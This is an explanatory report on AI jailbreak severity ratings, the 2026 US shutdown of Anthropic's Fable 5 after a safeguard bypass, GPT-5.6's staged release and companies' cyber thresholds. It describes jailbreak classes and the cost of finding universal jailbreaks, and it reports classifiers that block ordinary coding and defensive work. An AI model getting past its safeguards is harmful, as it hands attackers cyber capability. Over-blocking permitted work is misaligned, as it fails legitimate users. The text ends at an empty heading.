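# Shared ratings of AI security risk and government intervention in model launches

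## What is being rated, and why a launch can concern a government

AI security ratings grade how much harm someone could do with an AI model and how well its developer has guarded against that harm. Until the summer of 2026, each company described these risks and safeguards in its own terms. That June, the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw a newly launched model in a dispute over how serious a flaw in the model's safeguards was, and the two sides had no shared scale for judging it. AI companies have since drafted shared scales. Nobody has settled whether a bad rating should be able to delay or stop a launch, or who should do the rating.

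### Frontier models and their launches

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones arrive. In December 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Much of the difficulty comes from these models being general-purpose. A model that writes software well can also find mistakes in other people's software, and it is hard to give a model one skill without the other.

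A launch can take several forms, which differ in what the developer can still do afterwards. In a restricted preview, only a few approved organisations get access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 this way in June 2026, giving access to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. With general access, anyone can use the model through an app or a cloud service, but the model itself stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can still watch for misuse, tighten the filters or switch the model off.

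A developer gives all of that up by releasing the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it, and whoever runs the copy decides which filters to put around it. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety startup Gray Swan, argues that a company hosting such a model needs reasonable behaviour built in by default. Gray Swan's tests found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For a government that wants to prevent harm, the time before release therefore matters far more than the time after.

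Governments do not usually inspect software before it goes on sale, but AI companies themselves treat a few risks as exceptional, for reasons that would apply equally to a government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) includes a risk if the model adds something that existing tools do not, the damage could run to many victims or tens of billions of dollars, there is a credible path to that damage, and it could come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. Harm on that scale would fall largely on people who never agreed to the product's terms of use, such as patients in a hospital whose computers go down. The Forum's members apply this test to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear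 weapons, to AI systems acting on their own against human intentions, and to cyberattacks, which were the subject of the 2026 dispute.

### One skill, two uses

Cyber skills are dual use, meaning that the same ability helps people who protect computer systems and people who break into them. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files. A bank's security team might ask a model to list every vulnerability in the bank's code so that the team can fix them. A thief with a copy of the code could make the same request, word for word, and use the list to choose a way in.

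In July 2026, Anthropic published rules for Fable 5 that sort cyber requests into four classes. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. High-risk tasks are ones that security professionals also do every day, such as writing an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Whether such a task is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A model usually cannot check either, so Fable 5's filters aim to block these tasks too. Anthropic expects many low-risk tasks to go through, though the filters still block a large share of them out of caution. It does not intend the filters to block benign tasks, such as debugging or installing patches, and considers any such block a probable mistake.

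Anthropic treats vulnerability finding as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the same flaw, and as low-risk if they could. It justifies allowing the low-risk kind with an old argument from computer security, that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. Anthropic concedes that the reports help attackers somewhat, since a skilled person can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. Under this rule, a competitor's release of a better model can move the same request from the high-risk class to the low-risk one, an odd consequence that also appears in the rating of flaws.

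### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to keep people from misusing a model's abilities. They include training the model to decline dangerous requests, limiting who gets access, and monitoring for patterns of misuse. They also include safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

Any classifier will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and the developer can only choose which mistake it makes more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, the model turns down some ordinary work from programmers and from defenders,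 whose requests look the most like an attacker's.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes this to machine learning itself. A model learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, so the boundary is never exactly right. Better examples make it more accurate, but some gaps remain. News that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore not very informative, and what the jailbreak lets through matters much more.

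Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers but reaches only material in or near the safety margin, which the developer blocked out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do so little with them. Developers most fear the universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker can go from one task to the next without starting again.

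Organizations define a "universal" jailbreak differently. CNAS uses the term for a jailbreak that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains, but gives no number. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires the technique to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single domain, such as cyber. Two testers could therefore agree about what a jailbreak did but disagree about whether to call it universal.

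### Capability, safeguards and single flaws

People who discuss a model's risk may be rating any of three things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between them.

One thing being rated is the model's dangerous capability, meaning what it could do for an attacker without safeguards. Companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards or further review. The Frontier Model Forum reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds have converged on two questions: whether the model would significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it could carry out an entire attack with no human involved. The Forum acknowledges that "significantly" has no agreed meaning.

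The US government has also begun to rate capability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), requires a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own, runs those tests, and its director decides which models to designate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capability, does much of the government's other testing. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents from the summer use the older name.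 Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

A rating of safeguards, by contrast, measures how hard they are to get past. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks, several hundred thousand prompts in all, against four models and calculated what an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 for a technique that worked in every domain tested and $24 for cyber alone. The toolkit also found a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that success would cost more than $14,000.

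These prices depend on who is attacking. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Other testers measure hours of expert work. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 within hours, but the jailbreak at first worked only for single exchanges, and extending it to longer tasks took days. A model that looks very strong against an automated toolkit can therefore be somewhat weaker against a determined team.

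The remaining thing to rate is the severity of a single flaw, here a particular jailbreak. The draft scales for this rest mainly on capability gain, or uplift, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the baseline of existing tools and models. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft likewise advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access to a system, and not by the technique alone.

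Anthropic's two models of June 2026 show how far these ratings can diverge. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so their dangerous capability is identical, and Anthropic says it exceeds any other model's at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Their safeguards differ widely, because Mythos 5 went to trusted partners with fewer of them. Suppose a tester jailbreaks Fable 5 and gets it to point out a few bugs that several weaker models can also find. The severity of this flaw is close to zero, even though the model's capability is still extreme and its safeguards may still be among the strongest on the market. An official who hears that someone has jailbroken the world's best hacking model will reasonably think of everything it could do and rate its capability, while an engineer who reads the output will reasonably see a few unremarkable bugs and rate the severity of the flaw.

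Severity can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A rating can therefore fall without anyone fixing anything. Another company's carelessness can also lower it. If Grok 4.5 gives the same help for $24, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that offers no more than that adds little for an attacker. Rating flaws by the risk they add is a sensible way to decide which to repair first, but a more doubtful way to decide how much danger a society should accept. The Frontier Model Forum itself warned in 2025 of "risk creep", in which developers who each measure only what they add to the existing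 risk let the total rise.

### The model from ordinary software

For two decades, analysts have rated the severity of flaws in ordinary software on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They score each flaw from 0 to 10 by answering a fixed list of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker first needs a password or a user who clicks on something, and how much the attacker could then read, alter or shut down. The scores fall into bands from low to critical. A company with thousands of unrepaired flaws can use them to decide what to patch first, and a supplier and a government agency can mean roughly the same thing by "critical" even if they have never spoken.

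AI had no equivalent of CVSS when the June dispute broke out. Anthropic wrote afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for when to act. Outside researchers also lacked a safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak to a company, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Security specialists quickly took up the comparison with CVSS, for instance in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*.

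Anthropic published a draft five-level scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a draft cross-company version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is open for comment until December 21. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* roughly compares the Forum's draft to CVSS. However, a basic CVSS score rates the flaw itself, and Log4Shell has kept its 10 since 2021, while a jailbreak's score needs a date because it depends on what else an attacker could use at the time.

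### Who should decide

People disagree about who should decide whether a frontier model may launch, and on what measure of its danger. Some would leave the decision to developers, who would rate flaws on a shared scale they write themselves and cooperate with the government voluntarily. Others want the government to run a confidential review, because they consider tests of attack skills too sensitive to publish. US practice already leans that way, since the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. A third camp wants a standards body or a federal agency to review models under published rules that apply to every developer. Opponents of government review object to any such review before a launch, and fear that a voluntary scheme will become a licensing requirement.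 They can cite the June order, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls "voluntary in form" even as it creates secret benchmarks and a period for government review before release. The camps overlap, since Anthropic is drafting the industry's scale, but its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), from the same month as the dispute, also asks governments to require developers to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results.

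## How the US government halted Claude Fable 5 and staged the release of GPT-5.6

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, no agency had yet built the testing process that the order calls for. Officials therefore improvised. They forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch, and two weeks later they had OpenAI withhold its new model, GPT-5.6, from the general public. Much of the evidence about both cases comes from the companies and from anonymous officials and insiders, who contradict each other on several points.

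### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after they failed to agree on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic and the administration then fell out over the first Mythos model, which Anthropic had been giving to selected organisations since April. The government approved a list of 111 further recipients, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was nonetheless pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

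Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand, and that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Accounts of his reasons differ. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding on a scheduled call about something else, and that officials referred him to Bessent. They said he stressed his concern about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)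 cites a source who says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

Senior officials met on the morning of Friday, June 12, and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He joined three calls that day with about half a dozen of them, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and did not promise to take the model down. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", a senior White House official told POLITICO. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

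Lutnick required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not explicitly order a shutdown, but the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Officials seem to have intended the shutdown. When Amodei realised what the letter meant and called Lutnick back that night, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal,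 a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had so far offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

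### What the Amazon report contained

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. If those results are right, the finding would rank near the bottom of any scale based on capability gain. Anthropic counts it as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin.

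Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and stood to benefit from the result. The closest thing to an outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic privately showed her the report and asked for her opinion. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. The models produced fixes for this code, and the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes, in several steps and partly by hand. She considers this routine defensive work and thinks nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

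By her description, the report did not show Fable 5 discovering new vulnerabilities in software that people use. Her "scripts for testing repairs" and Anthropic's "exploit demonstration" may well be the same thing, since a common way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. An official could therefore see a weapon in a script that a security engineer could see as a test.

Many other security specialists took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports their argument that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that Chinese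 open-weight models trail the best American ones by only a few months. By Moussouris' account, her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Their letter is therefore good evidence of what rival models can do, which they know from daily use, but provides little evidence about what Amazon found.

### The officials' account

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account on X on June 13, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused.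 Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Officials had also asked the NSA, which answered that it believed users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. This is the strongest evidence on the government's side, because the NSA knows a great deal about attacks and had no commercial stake in the answer. But the people who passed on its conclusion did not say what the agency had tested or how much of the model's ability it had accessed.

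The government may also have had more evidence than the Amazon report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If so, Anthropic and Moussouris were judging only part of the evidence. However, Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak, and the fix it later announced targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. This suggests that the report was central to the government's case.

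Both sides agree that Amodei did not take the model down when officials wanted it removed, but they disagree about almost everything else in the conversation. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the government imposed controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody begged or even asked, and that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models without providing details of the threat. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything. Publicly, Anthropic objected to the remedy, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new launches.

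Several officials complained less about the flaw than about Anthropic's attitude to it. "The crux of the issue was the lack of seriousness," one person familiar with the government's thinking told POLITICO, adding that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials who had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb could not understand why he would keep a model online with a known flaw in its safeguards. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about Fable 5. A shared severity scale might have settled how bad the jailbreak was, but it would not have restored the government's trust in Anthropic or resolved any suspicion about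 access to Mythos.

### How the standoff ended

Tom Brown, an Anthropic cofounder, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, led the negotiations from the weekend on. On Monday, June 15, the company's security researchers met staff from CAISI and the national cyber director's office at the Commerce Department, but the meeting left the controls in place. According to press accounts from that week, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

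By June 18, the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework to grade the severity of jailbreaks and guide possible government intervention, according to POLITICO's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules*. The negotiators wanted common benchmarks for how far a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, which capabilities it exposes, and what its practical consequences are. POLITICO's sources took the talks as a sign that officials now accepted Anthropic's original defence that no model can be completely immune to jailbreaks.

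Anthropic announced a narrower plan at the end of the month. The company said it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and promised to begin deploying countermeasures immediately for the worst class of jailbreak. It did not say what score would justify government intervention, which had been half the purpose of the talks POLITICO described.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. On Friday, June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners, the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported. He could still change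 the list at any time and bring back the licence requirement, according to The State of AI. The government may have allowed Mythos 5 back first because it could control who used the model, which it could not do with a product open to anyone.

The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after almost nineteen days offline. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Those results suggest that the fix did little to limit what an attacker could learn and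 mainly inconvenienced ordinary users.

Anthropic said that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as insufficient, Anthropic made more, and the heads of various agencies gradually gave their approval. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a weakness that needs fixing.

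Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, some of which continued work already under way:

- It will give designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the model's capabilities and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 set up.
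- It will create teams for joint research on government priorities and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The commitments contain no numbers or time limits, and they do not require Anthropic to wait for approval before a launch. The company also did not announce any promise from the government in return, such as a limit on how long a test may take.

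### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The national cyber director's office and the White House's science policy office asked the company to release the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had begun showing officials the model's abilities before the government acted against Anthropic.

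This time the government had a different kind of reason. A source told Axios that it intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and mentioned no particular flaw, so a severity score for jailbreaks would not have applied. The government intervened even though OpenAI, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), put its strongest version below the level it calls "Cyber Critical". OpenAI chose that rating because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The company added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

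On Wednesday, June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited release and spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware, citing unnamed sources, reports that Lutnick warned Altman against a public release without that approval. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the preview began with around 20 companies on Friday, June 26, the same day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5.

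It is less clear who chose those companies. The Information reported that Altman wrote in a staff memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. By the company's account in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it sent names and the government gave feedback. None of these descriptions identifies the office that made the decisions or its grounds for turning a customer down.

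OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but publicly objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company said it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. According to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not say what they were.

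Sources disagree about whether the government approved the launch. One told Axios that the administration had approved it, but a White House official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide timing and scope. A week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as CyberScoop reported in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The official may be right that permission isn't formally required, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market when it made its request to OpenAI, and few companies would have treated that request as optional.

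### No criteria, no deadline, no appeal

Officials had not published how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, or how capable a model must be to count as "Mythos-like", so neither company could check in advance what would get its model stopped. Anthropic had put Fable 5 through government testing and, by its own account, heard no objection, but it received the order three days after launch. OpenAI could not learn much from that experience because it had no insight into Anthropic's talks with the White House, a source told Axios.

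Neither company had any assurance at the start that its wait would be short, though both waits turned out to be. Anthropic's side said the company had 90 minutes to act, while Lutnick's licence requirement applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg story in NewsTimes (2026). Altman could tell OpenAI's staff only that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview began.

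There was also no published procedure for appealing the decision to someone else. Anthropic had to fly its engineers to Washington and negotiate with the officials who had issued the order. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without criteria or an appeal, the government can favour some companies and leave others without recourse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that it showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". In August, senators objected in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the department and Anthropic had settled the matter out of public view.

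Both companies accepted some government role in model launches. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe launches through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Altman thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

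## How companies classify models by capability

AI companies were sorting whole models into risk classes before anyone tried to rate individual jailbreaks. A company tests what a model could do for an attacker, then assigns it a class that determines which safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, building on an idea from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025.

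These policies have many names, but this report calls them all "safety frameworks". They began as voluntary promises. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

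### From a threat to a release decision

A company starts by naming a risk, most commonly cyberattacks, biological weapons or the automation of AI research. It then writes a threat scenario that sets out who attacks, which vulnerabilities they use, and how much damage they do. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to break the attack into the steps an attacker must complete and find the ones where attackers now get stuck. For example, a small criminal gang that wants to shut down a regional power company can probably already write a convincing phishing email, so a model that writes better ones would help it little. A model that finds an unknown vulnerability in the power company's control software would help much more if the gang has never managed to find one itself.

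The AI company turns that missing skill into a capability threshold. It could instead base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could also set a limit on the risk itself, meaning the probability of an attack and the damage it would cause, but nobody can estimate those reliably. Most companies have settled on capability as a compromise.

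Then the company tests the model. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range simulates a whole network. In a controlled trial, people attempt the same tasks with and without the model's help. All of these tests can give misleading results. A model may have seen the published solution to a puzzle during training, and a cyber range often has no active defenders. Companies also give their models different tools, which makes their scores hard to compare.

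Scores can also change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its second-highest class. The Forum recommends combining several tests before classifying a model, but says it is unclear which combination is enough.

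A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it adds the safeguards that the class requires and judges the remaining risk acceptable. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions under which the company would halt a release. Companies make these decisions internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

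In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached Critical, its top class for cyber ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was already using isolated test environments and limiting the model's access to networks and tools, and that it paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, making Astra the first model the company had put in that class. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

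Even a model in the top class can be launched, but its safeguards have to meet a higher standard, and the company that wants to launch it decides whether they do. OpenAI had said it would first ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities, but its framework leaves the decision with OpenAI.

### Three companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two demanding classes, High and Critical. Google DeepMind has one cyber level for misuse, and Anthropic's main safety policy has none. The table gives the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds as the Forum recorded them in January 2026. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the Critical level in September.

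| Company | Level | Ability that reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber level in its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | None defined | No safeguards tied to a cyber class; a separate compliance document covers cyber |
| OpenAI | High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls during development |
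| OpenAI | Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI plans no release |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Protection against misuse and theft of the model; no release if the protection falls short |

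Anthropic's row has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because the company described its June models as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its policy listed cyber operations until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. The policy's change log shows no cyber threshold added or removed between February and July, so the version in force during the June dispute probably had none either.

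To comply with California's law, Anthropic published a second framework that describes how it assesses and reduces the risk of cyber offence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber that are separate from the classes in the table. Outsiders may therefore have to look in two places to learn how a company rates a model's cyber risk.

Anthropic's February rewrite also changed how its thresholds work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the early versions required a set of safeguards at each capability level, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place and Anthropic had checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

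The current policy instead calls for a strong argument that the model is safe, without specifying what the argument must contain. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. That is a serious argument, but the change makes the company's decisions harder to predict. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

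Five companies could classify the same model differently based on the same test result. Suppose testers find that a model helps a computer science student with some training in hacking to discover valuable new vulnerabilities in poorly secured software, and then writes and runs the exploits automatically, but fails against well-defended targets. OpenAI would probably rate this model High but not Critical. The model would cross Amazon's threshold, which concerns moderately skilled attackers like this student. It would probably cross none of Meta's hacking thresholds, which involve breaking into a fully patched corporate network or exploiting popular software that follows good security practice. Google DeepMind would first have to estimate how much additional harm the model could cause, and Anthropic's main policy would not assign it a cyber class.

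### What the companies agree on, and the problem of the baseline

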